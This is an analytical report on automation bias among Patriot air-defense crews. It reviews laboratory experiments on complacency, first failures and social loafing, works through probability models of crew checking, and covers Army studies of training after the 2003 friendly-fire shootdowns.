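Air defenders have faced danger that a laboratory cannot recreate. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* (2026), the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones over 14 months of conflict with Iran, including 125 missiles during the Twelve-Day War of 2025. Noel Del Real, its command chief warrant officer, told the magazine that soldiers first accept that they are the enemy's main target. He said they then go into a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode" and accept that they are "holding the line for the entire joint force".

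This testimony comes from a senior figure with an interest in presenting his soldiers well. He is still well informed, and his account makes it unlikely that crews under attack are as detached as students in a cubicle. But vigilance for incoming missiles is different from skepticism about a label. A soldier who feels responsible for protecting everyone else may search the display harder for threats and also be quicker to believe that a track is one. Frequent real attacks add to this tendency. When most tracks labeled hostile really are hostile, following the label is usually right, and a mislabeled friendly aircraft is harder to pick out.

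A shortage of missiles also gives a crew a reason to check before firing, apart from the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Aviation Week cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, that the stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen from 2,330 before the war to between 759 and 827 by late July 2026.

Researchers could use console records to test whether danger changes how often crews check a track against another source. They could compare quiet days with the hours after an attack began, analyzing tracks labeled hostile separately from the rest. They would also need to follow the crews for months because, as Wilkins noted, most accountability experiments are short and nobody knows how long their effects last. Nobody knows how long the vigilance that Del Real described lasts, either.

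## Whether short sessions miss the effects of long use

Over months of duty with few serious failures, a Patriot crew could come to trust its software too much or learn where the software goes wrong. The main experiments on this question ran for about two hours, so they cannot show the effects of months of use, but they suggest that people handle an aid's first failure worse than a later one. This matters more on duty than in a laboratory because failures on duty are rare, so most of them are the first a crew has met.

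### How long use could change an operator

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, described two feedback loops. In one, correct advice builds trust and reduces checking, as the attention account predicts. In the other, a failure lowers trust and restores checking. They expected a single failure to outweigh many successes. Both loops operate when an aid fails every few minutes, but if it fails once a year, the first can run for months without interruption.

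The result would be a kind of habituation, which means responding less and less to something that keeps happening without consequences. A habituated operator might skip a check or carry it out without taking in what the display shows.

Long use can also weaken the skills that an operator needs when the automation fails. Manzey and colleagues tested this in their first experiment, in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. Most of them worked by hand at first, then with an aid, then by hand again. One version of the aid only diagnosed faults, a second also recommended actions, and a third carried out the actions once the student agreed. From the first manual block to the last, students who used either of the first two versions became better at stabilizing the system. Students who used the third did not, although they still improved at diagnosing faults.

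So the students failed to develop the particular skill that the automation replaced. In air defense, the software classifies tracks, so the skill most at risk is judging a track from its speed and path. The loss in the experiment was small, but Manzey and colleagues warned that a few hours in a laboratory might understate the loss in real use.

Experience can also make checking more efficient. Over time, the same students checked fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they still checked more than 90% of those they needed to verify a diagnosis. Counting all their checks would have made them look complacent, when they had mostly learned which readings to check. Bagheri and Jamieson's finding that participants monitored more efficiently over time fits this explanation. A crew on a long deployment might likewise learn that a neighboring radar tends to create false tracks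 in one part of the sky, and concentrate its checks there.

### Two hours with an imperfect monitor

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Their 40 participants each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed.

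*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report to the US Navy, gives more detail on what appears to be one of the two experiments. The 24 participants practiced all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The researchers then told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to watch for malfunctions it missed.

Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants and nine (56%) for others. For a third group, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

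In the first ten minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability and those using automation with alternating reliability did not differ significantly in how many malfunctions they caught that the automation had missed. In every later block, those with alternating reliability caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate with constant reliability stayed low. An experiment can therefore detect complacency well within a single session.

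For the final 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown. Participants who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved but still did not perform as well as the others. An air-defense crew would have far less than 20 minutes to adjust.

When reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference to complacency. Participants whose automation missed nearly half of the malfunctions were about as complacent as those whose automation missed one in eight. The researchers suggested that people form an early view of a device that behaves consistently and then stop revising that view. They thought the same could happen with automation that is right 99% to 100% of the time, but did not test this.

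Another explanation is that the participants often didn't know what they had missed. A participant who caught a malfunction saw the gauge return to center at once, but an unnoticed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds. A participant who missed most malfunctions would have thought the automation much better than it was, and the difference between 56% and 87.5% reliability could have been hard to see.

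Participants who had only the gauges to watch caught malfunctions very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied, so time alone did not cause the problem. This supports the view that complacency comes from competition for attention. It also suggests that a long deployment would do the most harm to a crew with many other tasks during its shifts.

How alert a Patriot crew stays depends largely on whether the software's reliability seems constant. Hawley described the software as unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. A crew that moves between empty and crowded airspace might therefore see enough variation to stay alert, but one that spends months under the same few air routes probably would not.

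### The first failure

The first-failure effect is a poor response to an automated system's first error after a long run of correct performance. Experiments in which the aid fails every few minutes mostly don't measure this effect, because participants soon learn that the aid can be wrong. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer by having people monitor an automated system that failed only once in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss the failure late in the session than early, and did worse when they had other tasks. This is consistent with habituation, but a general loss of alertness would produce the same pattern.

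In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues separated the effect of length of use from the effect of experiencing a failure. They randomly divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22, all using the most automated version of the aid. Two groups worked with it for 30 minutes before it gave a critical wrong diagnosis, and the other two groups worked with it for two hours. At each duration, one group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The table shows how many students followed the critical wrong diagnosis.

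| | After 30 minutes (5 correct diagnoses) | After two hours (20 correct diagnoses) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis. Longer use made no significant difference, though students who had worked for two hours made slightly fewer errors. Students who had seen no failure did not check significantly less over the two hours. This is evidence against the prediction that people check less and less during a long run without failures, at least over two hours and among students who had just learned that they should verify every diagnosis.

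But the comparison rests on only 11 errors. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the extra 90 minutes runs from −16 to +12 percentage points, so the extra time could still increase errors substantially. It is also unclear how long an early failure protects against later errors. After half an hour, six students without an early failure had erred, compared with none who had experienced one, but after two hours the counts were three and two.

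After one early failure, the students' trust in the aid returned to its original level once it had given about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it closely throughout. They checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. An operator who says they trust a system again may therefore still be checking it carefully.

Of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the display had shown a much lower one. Manzey and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing". If months of duty turn a check into a routine, a crew could open every window on its console without taking in the readings, and the console records would still show a complete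 check.

### What practice with failures teaches

If the first failure is the dangerous one, an army could have crews experience it in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people and an earlier version of the life-support task. Participants who met rare wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had not. The practice reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis when one finally came, and those who did had generally not checked it properly.

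The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure that people have practiced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained another 24 people. Some experienced failures in which the alarm did not sound, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced these failures relied less on alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did, and made as many commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 75% of participants in this experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

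An operator can thus learn that the software misses threats without learning that it mislabels friendly aircraft. Similarly, during a long deployment, a crew whose software misses several drones may start checking other sources for unreported threats but still believe every label the software shows.

### How rarely a crew would meet a failure

Suppose the software fails on a share *f* of contacts, and that failures are independent of each other. The chance that a crew meets at least one failure in *n* contacts is

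$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A crew is almost certain (99.997%) to meet a failure within 100 contacts if the software fails on 10% of them, but the chance is only about 9.5% if it fails on 0.1%. These rates are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon system, but the first is close to the rate in many experiments, where participants learn within minutes that the aid can be wrong. At the lower rate, about half of crews would still have seen no failure after 693 contacts.

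The same calculation shows how many failures would be a crew's first. On average, a crew meets *nf* failures, and at most one of those can be the first. The share of all failures that are first failures is therefore

$$\frac{1-(1-f)^n}{nf}$$

Over 100 contacts, about 10% of the software's failures would be an operator's first if it fails on a tenth of contacts, and about 95% would be if it fails on one in a thousand. Suppose operators behaved like the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, who followed 20.4% of wrong recommendations at a first failure and 4.5% later. They would then follow about 6% of all wrong recommendations from the software that fails more often and almost 20% from the software that fails less often. This difference would come only from how rare the failures are, since the operators would be equally careful in both cases.

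A more reliable system would still cause far fewer wrong decisions in total, since 20% of very few failures is less than 6% of many. The calculation also assumes that crews remember a failure throughout their service, but the longest gap between failures in the experiment was about two hours. If crews forget, they would respond to even more failures as if each were their first.

### Failures that nobody learns of

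A failure can make a crew more careful only if the crew finds out about it. In the life-support task, a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair saw the warning light stay red. The undergraduates in the original flight experiment may not have had such a clear signal. They followed most of the wrong recommendations they received, so repeated failures evidently did not make most of them wary. A student who never looked at the gauges might not have realized that the aid had failed.

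Air defense crews rarely get a clear signal that the software was wrong. If it labels an airliner as unknown and the airliner flies out of range, the crew may never learn what it was. If the software misses a harmless aircraft, the crew has no reason to ask why. Mistakes that end in a crash or an explosion are much more likely to be discovered.

Let *k* be the chance that a crew learns of a given failure. The chance that it has learned of at least one after *n* contacts is then

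$$1-(1-kf)^n$$

If the software failed on 0.1% of contacts, about 63% of crews would have experienced a failure after 1,000 contacts. If crews learned of only one failure in ten, fewer than 10% of crews would know they had experienced one. The others would have as much confidence in their software as a crew whose software had never failed.

An army could increase *k* by reviewing recorded tracks after each shift and telling crews which labels were wrong. Reports from other units would help too, though probably less. In the experiment with the silent alarm, people who were only told that failures might occur made more omission errors than people who had experienced them. However, a general warning is weaker than a report of a specific failure, which the experiment did not test.

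### From two hours to 500 days

Automation researchers use "long" very differently from soldiers. Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared short and long training with automation in an experiment on 120 non-pilots, and the long training took 60 minutes. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. The students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment came to the laboratory on three days but spent two of those sessions on familiarization and practice. None of these studies followed operators for months. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that the effects usually develop over "months and years" in real use and that experiments have to imitate this within a couple of hours.

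In July 2025 General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, said a Patriot battalion had been in the Middle East "for close to 500 days". *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* (Trevithick, 2025) quotes him as calling Patriot the Army's "most stressed force element". Ships' crews also serve for long periods. The destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. returned to Hawaii in September 2026 after 301 days away, including more than 106 without a scheduled port call, according to *First elements of USS Abraham Lincoln strike group return home* (Barrett, 2026).

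An operator who worked an eight-hour shift on half of 500 days would spend 2,000 hours at the console, a thousand times as long as the two hours in the experiments and too long to extrapolate a trend from them. Over 500 days, soldiers may rotate home, new software may arrive, and drills may interrupt failure-free runs. Any one soldier also may not have been in the region as long as the battalion.

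Combat doesn't necessarily correct overtrust either. On June 23, 2025, Patriot crews helped defend Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles, in what the Pentagon called the largest salvo of Patriot interceptors ever fired. A success on that scale could easily raise the crews' trust in all the system's labels, even though they learned a great deal about how it handles ballistic missiles and almost nothing about whether it would recognize a friendly aircraft.

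Researchers could plant one realistic wrong label in a crew's simulator drills, in the first week for some crews and after six months for others. Half of the crews in each group would have met a planted failure earlier. If crews followed the wrong label more often after six months, even when they had met an earlier failure, the short experiments would have missed a real effect of time. The design would also show whether the protection from an early failure lasts longer than two hours.

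Such a study would have to record how long crew members had worked with each other as well as with the software. The two can differ widely on deployment. For example, the Gettysburg had spent only seven days in theater with its strike group before the 2024 shootdown.

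## Whether a crew catches what one person misses

Three people share a Patriot shelter, so if one trusts a wrong label, the other two could notice. In experiments, though, pairs of students made about as many errors with an automated aid as students working alone, and people checked an aid less when they believed a partner was also checking it. The student pairs had no ranks or separate sources of information, while an air-defense crew has both. Separate information should help a crew catch more errors than the pairs did, and deference to rank should make it catch fewer, but little research on military teams measures these effects separately.

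### How much a second person could add

Suppose each of two people misses a fault with probability *p*. If they check independently, both miss it with probability *p*². If they tend to miss the same faults, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, the probability becomes

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

In the original flight experiment, students with an aid missed about 40% of the events the aid did not announce. At that rate, two people checking independently would both miss 16% of them. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 28%, and with a correlation of 1 they would both miss 40%, no better than one person.

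Two operators in a shelter can miss the same thing because they look at similar displays, get busy at the same times, and have seen the same software be right for months.

A partner can also change *p* itself by making each person try harder or less hard. Skitka reviewed evidence for both effects before testing pairs. In a 1920 experiment by Allport, 93% of people came up with more word associations with others present than alone. But in a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. An air defender's job is much more like spotting flashes than like thinking of words.

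Loafing alone would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of a second person. If one person misses 40% of events, two independent checkers would each have to miss 63% to do as badly together.

### Student pairs in the flight simulation

Skitka's experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same flight task as in the original experiment, again with six unannounced events and six wrong recommendations. In each pair, the researchers randomly made one student the pilot and the other the copilot. Both had to monitor the map and gauges, but only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The copilot also worked through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

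On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations (54%). Having a partner made no significant difference to either number, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) concluded that teams and individuals were equally likely to make either error.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the data allow. If each partner had checked independently and as well as a student working alone, the overall average of 1.85 misses would imply about 2.6 for a student alone and 1.1 for a pair. The experiment would almost certainly have detected that gap of 1.5 misses, but it could easily have overlooked a gap of 0.5 because scores varied widely. The result is therefore strong evidence against the full benefit of an independent second checker, but only weak evidence against a modest benefit.

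It is also unclear why the copilots added so little. They may have loafed, been kept from looking at the gauges by the multiplication, or noticed a problem but failed to tell the pilot within the ten seconds available. The researchers counted errors but did not record where each student looked.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training, which students received whether they worked alone or in pairs.

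| What the students learned | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the other instruments | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 (43%) |

Students who learned about the two errors followed significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. None of the training reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect on either error.

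A likely reason for the difference is that a recommendation prompts a forewarned person to check, while an unannounced event comes with no prompt. If so, a briefing on automation bias might lead a Patriot crew to question a hostile label without helping it notice a missile that the software ranked low. Plenty of commission errors also remained after the training, but having a partner did not noticeably increase the number caught.

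Mosier and colleagues ran a companion study with professional pilots in a NASA simulator. Skitka reported that automation bias remained a problem in these crews too, which makes it harder to attribute the student results to inexperience. But every pilot flew in a crew of two, with no comparison group flying alone, so the study shows that a qualified second pilot does not eliminate the errors but not how many that pilot prevents. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite the version published in 2001 as evidence that teams had no obvious advantage over individuals, but that comparison is weak without lone pilots in the same experiment.

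### Checking less because someone else is checking

Unlike the flight experiment, a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues in Berlin measured how often each person checked the automated system. As Cymek and colleagues describe it, the experiment compared people who believed they were monitoring the system alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. Those who believed they had a crewmate checked less and were at greater risk of omission errors.

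Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same pattern among 46 people supervising a simulated chemical plant. Participants with a supposed crewmate checked less and were more likely to miss surprise failures. The effect was smaller in a third group, whose members expected feedback on their own monitoring.

Neither experiment compared a pair's combined performance with that of one person. Two people who each check less than one person working alone can still check more between them. Cymek and colleagues tested this directly with 36 people, nearly all students. Each participant did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change a coolant, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, the participant had to click two readings. Partners sat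 side by side with a wall between them, could not talk, and knew that only their team result would count. The system made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes, all correct.

| | Diagnoses fully checked | Diagnoses left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 (78%) | 32 |
| Each partner in a pair | 85 (59%) | 59 |
| At least one of the two partners | 125 (87%) | 19 |

If two people had worked independently and each had checked as much as a person working alone, they would have left only about seven diagnoses unchecked. People working alone left 32 unchecked and the actual pairs left 19, so adding a second person achieved about half of the possible gain. Cymek and colleagues stress that the pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone (*p* = 0.18), and conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. With so few pairs, though, the result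 is also compatible with a useful benefit.

Reduced effort explains the loss better than a tendency to skip the same diagnoses. If partners who each checked 59% of the diagnoses had chosen independently, they would have left about 25 unchecked, slightly more than they did. The wall between them probably helped, since it kept them from copying each other.

Partners reported feeling about as motivated, and as responsible for the task, as people working alone. If this is also true of soldiers, a commander cannot tell whether a crew is loafing by asking its members how responsible they feel. The gap in checking also grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and partners slightly less. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes.

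That experiment contained no failures to catch, but the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) did. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners combined did no better than one person. But when partners expected individual feedback afterward, each performed about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

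A second person can still help even if working in a pair lowers each person's detection rate by 25%. If a person alone finds 60% of failures and each partner finds 45%, two independent partners together find 70%. The drop cancels the whole benefit only when one person alone would find about 89% or more, which leaves little for a second person to add. A lone operator would probably catch a much smaller share of wrong Patriot labels, so a second operator could be worth having even if both slack off a little, as long as they do not miss the same labels.

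### Loafing over long shifts and in larger crews

Loafing may be worse on duty than in these laboratory experiments, where participants know that someone is watching them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, researchers including Cymek suggest that people lose much more motivation on long shifts with routine tasks and little feedback. They have not measured this effect, and Cymek says it still needs to be tested on skilled workers in real workplaces.

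A quiet night in a Patriot shelter fits the description, but a crew has protections that the Berlin pairs lacked. Its members can see and hear one another, and each has some duties that nobody else performs. Karau and Williams, whose work Cymek and colleagues cite, argue that people loaf when they do not expect their effort to affect an outcome they value. An operator who knows that a missed check could kill an allied pilot has more reason to make the effort, unless they assume someone else has already checked.

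The partner a person relies on can be a machine. In the experiment that Robohub describes, researchers told participants that they were in a team with a robot and showed them its work. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, extend the idea of social loafing to people who follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyze them. An operator who works alone with classification software may therefore treat it as a partner who has done the checking. If so, adding a second operator would let each rely on both the software and the other operator.

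The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding people could eventually make a system less safe. According to Cymek and colleagues, he considered a case in which loafing reduced each person's reliability by about 15% with every person added. In that case, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

The figures depend on what share of faults one person catches alone. Suppose it is 90%, and each added person lowers everyone's rate by 13.5 percentage points (15% of the original rate). Two people then catch 94.5% between them, three catch 94.9%, four 93.5% and five 89.3%. A three-person Patriot crew would be near the best size, but the comparison holds only if all three check labels, and one of them mainly handles communications.

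Sagan was writing more broadly about the number of guards at nuclear plants. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same reply applies to air defense, because the 15% figure is an assumption and individual feedback removed most of the loafing in the 2018 experiments.

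### Separate information, a duty to object, and rank

Members of an air-defense crew can miss a wrong label even if nobody loafs, because the display may contain no sign that it is wrong. Let *s* be the chance of this, and suppose that when there is a sign, each of *n* people misses it independently with probability *p*. The chance that they all miss the fault is

$$s + (1-s)\,p^{\,n}$$

If 30% of faults can't be detected from a display, and each person looking at it independently misses 40% of the rest, then one person misses 58% of all faults, two miss 41% and three miss 34%. Adding more people at the same display can't bring the figure below 30%. Someone who sees data from another radar can catch some of the faults that the display doesn't show, so a call to headquarters may be a better check than another operator at the console.

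A crew member's separate information helps only if it reaches the person who decides. In a Patriot shelter, the communications operator may hear that a friendly aircraft is returning to base while the officer sees a track labeled as a missile. If the operator does not connect the report to the track, or mentions it too late, the crew does no better than an officer alone. Similarly, the copilots in the flight experiment could prevent an error only by speaking up in time.

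A duty to object should help with this, but it can also make a crew reject more correct labels. Suppose a crew fires only if two operators, judging independently, both accept the label. If each would accept 40% of wrong labels, together they accept only 16%. But if each would reject 10% of correct labels, together they reject 19%, and some of those tracks will be real missiles. A rule this strict makes sense in airspace full of friendly aircraft, but much less sense during a mass ballistic missile attack.

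Rank discourages objections in a Patriot crew, because a sergeant would have to contradict an officer. The students in the flight experiment received their roles at random, so a copilot had no superior to contradict. Airline crews are a closer parallel, because the captain is usually older and better paid than the first officer and is legally responsible for the flight. A first officer who sees a problem may hesitate to mention it, or may assume the captain has a good reason.

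A sergeant who defers in this way adds nothing to the crew's decision, even after reading the track correctly and independently. Investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown reported a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. An officer could keep the benefit of a second judgment by asking for the sergeant's assessment before giving his or her own.

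Shared displays may also help a crew. In a study for the US Air Force, Endsley (1999) used a simulated aircraft-defense task to test whether shared displays and shared mental models (a common understanding of the task) improve a team's situation awareness. The Navy teams in the TADMUS tests needed to talk less to clarify the situation when they had a better display. But a team can coordinate well while relying on a wrong label. If everyone sees the same "hostile" symbol, they may agree quickly and take their agreement as confirmation, even though they all relied on the same software.

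In *Examining the effects of communication training and team composition*, Adelman, Christian and colleagues (1998) tested Patriot teams on two kinds of aircraft identification task. They varied communication training and three aspects of team composition, and predicted that the training would make teams communicate significantly more. More communication should help most when one member has evidence that the others lack, and least when everyone is reading out the same label. The experiment compared Patriot teams only with one another, so it cannot show how many of a lone operator's wrong identifications a team would prevent.

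## What training studies and exercises show

In a military exercise, trained crews work on their own equipment and the organizers know which aircraft are friendly, a combination that neither the laboratory nor combat offers. But exercises rarely include crews who work without the software's labels, so they usually lack the comparison that made the original flight experiment informative. Crews also know that they are being tested and are not under fire.

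Patriot crews targeted friendly aircraft in several tests before the 2003 shootdowns, and later studies found serious weaknesses in how the Army trained them. This makes it likely that crews relied too much on the software. But the published results do not show how often crews accepted a wrong label from the software, or how often they would have made the same mistake without that label.

### Friendly aircraft targeted in tests

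Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that soldiers operating Patriot in tests with real, piloted aircraft would have shot down friendly planes if the missiles had been real. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, and the military later confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000.

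Nobody in these tests was under attack, so fear of an incoming missile cannot be the only reason that crews target friendly aircraft. But two mistakes in one exercise could be two out of 20 friendly aircraft or two out of 2,000. Even a proper rate would combine the software's errors with the crew's. Let *m* be the chance that the software labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, and *a* the chance that the crew accepts the wrong label. If crews target friendly aircraft only when the label is wrong, the share they target is

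$$m \cdot a$$

A rate of 2% could mean that the software mislabels 2% of friendly aircraft and the crew always follows it, or that the software mislabels 20% and the crew catches nine out of ten mistakes. The two cases would call for very different remedies, and only the first would suggest severe automation bias.

Stone's *All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team* describes a two-week exercise that the armed forces held over the Gulf of Mexico in September 1995 to reduce friendly fire. Patriot and Hawk missile crews and the crews of two Aegis cruisers had to distinguish friendly fighters from aircraft playing the enemy. The crews had already rehearsed the scenario in a linked simulation, which made it less surprising. The organizers collected data on equipment, tactics and doctrine, but Stone wrote that the exercise "was not evaluating the operators".

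Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of the Army's work on fitting the Patriot system to its operators. A series of tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested this assumption, and operators' training did not cover the known weaknesses. When human errors appeared in tests, officials often dismissed them as isolated training problems that units could fix later, but most were never fixed.

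### The Army Research Laboratory's work on Patriot crews

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of them destroyed friendly aircraft. Official boards had already reconstructed both incidents by the time Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defense artillery, turned to the Army Research Laboratory in 2004. He asked it to investigate how air defense had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation".

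The laboratory's team, led by the psychologist John Hawley, spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing experts around Fort Bliss in Texas, and watching crews train and operate. The team partly followed Dekker's guide to investigating human error. Dekker also criticized "complacency" as an explanation.

Hawley traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 then encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system. Training rewarded crews for completing routines, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The team concluded that crews had shown automation bias, but it assigned much of the responsibility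 to the organization because the operators had done what their training and culture encouraged.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) lists eight faults the researchers had routinely observed in training. For example, crews often played through a simulated battle without an expert at hand to tell them why a decision was good or bad. Instructors checked separate tasks against detailed standards, so a trainee could pass every task and still not know how to fight an air battle. Course lengths were fixed, whether or not trainees had learned the material.

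Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, distinguished routine expertise, the ability to handle situations that are what they seem, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognize and handle surprises. Experts they interviewed often described the entry-level crew certification as a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares also warned that a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same people, who begin to recognize it and tailor their actions to it. A high score in a familiar exercise may therefore be a poor guide to how a crew would respond to a wrong label it had not seen before.

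The team mainly recommended that the Army redesign operators' roles so that soldiers, not the software, decided whether to fire, and that it reconsider how much expertise the job required. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, made similar recommendations a month later and called for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

### What the team saw and what it inferred

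After the first report, the team followed a unit in 2005 and 2006 as it prepared to test new Patriot software, which the Army had developed partly to fix the problems of 2003. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the performance goals. Hawley wrote that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them, including dropped tracks and lost network connections, were "still all-too-frequent" during the test.

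This shows the problem persisted beyond the two crews involved in 2003, but it does not separate automation bias from other causes. The software was new, the Army was trying out a new command post at the same time, and the soldiers were poorly prepared. A crew that loses a friendly aircraft's track and then shoots at the aircraft may have lacked the evidence to identify it. Hawley himself warned that inadequate training undermined the test's validity.

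The diagnosis of automation bias also partly predated the study. Vane described excessive trust in automation when he commissioned the work, and the team took the concept from existing research. Its first technical report, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), is largely an introduction to that research. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley said the crews had behaved as the literature on automation suggested they might. The team's findings therefore fit the laboratory results but do not independently confirm them, because those results helped the team interpret what it found.

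The team could see the weaknesses in training for itself, by contrast, but had to infer that they made crews accept wrong labels. It had no well-trained crews for comparison, and an untrained crew can make the same mistake by misreading the evidence. In the model of skill and checking, poor training could lower the chance that a crew looks at the evidence (*v*) or the chance that it understands what it sees (*r*). Rote drills might lower both.

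The claim about expertise rests mainly on general research. Hawley and Mares cited an estimate that reaching an entry level of expertise in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. They did not measure how crews' errors fell with experience, so the figure is a poor guide to how many hours a crew needs to be safe. Concern about inexperienced operators is still reasonable, since Hawley found that Army personnel practices often moved operators on before they became proficient.

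After the shootdowns, some Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that crews apparently wanted a "second look" before an engagement. The Army then added Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to fire but avoids the drawbacks of standby. The units' use of standby is some of the best field evidence that Patriot crews can become more cautious. Students in the laboratory also became more cautious after seeing an aid fail, though most of these crews had only heard about the failure. But an operator can still consent without checking the label.

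The team had less success with training. It worked with the Air Defense School to try out a course in which expert operators coached soldiers from a working Patriot unit and gave them constant feedback. Hawley reported positive results but gave no figures. Units gained access to the new training equipment but made few changes to how they taught. In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's test director as saying that Patriot needed operator expertise "that exceeds the current Army training standard". According to DOT&E, the director's office, the Army's test of a later software version in 2009 and 2010 had no sustained-operations phase, so it could not show whether operators checked less over long periods of duty.

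### Later training studies

A second Army organization, the Army Research Institute, took up the training problem in the 2010s. In *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) reviewed the earlier work and grouped its concerns into operator expertise, skill decay, and crew communication. They proposed that the Army identify its training needs by studying experts and whole teams as well as lists of individual tasks.

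Graves and colleagues then built a computer-based trainer for the decisions that Patriot crews find hardest. They tested it on 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg. Most were tactical control assistants, the crew members who launch the missiles, and 11 had been in their current assignment for six months or less. The soldiers looked at a series of radar pictures, chose or ranked possible actions, and marked the information that had influenced them. The program scored their answers by how closely they matched the consensus of Patriot experts.

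| Module | Average score |
|---|---|
| Beginner | 76% |
| Intermediate | 64% |
| Advanced 1 | 53% |
| Advanced 2 | 42% |
| Advanced 3 | 48% |

(The recovery in the last module may be an error. The item counts for its three problems add up to 19, but the percentage is based on 15. With 19 items, the average would be 39%.)

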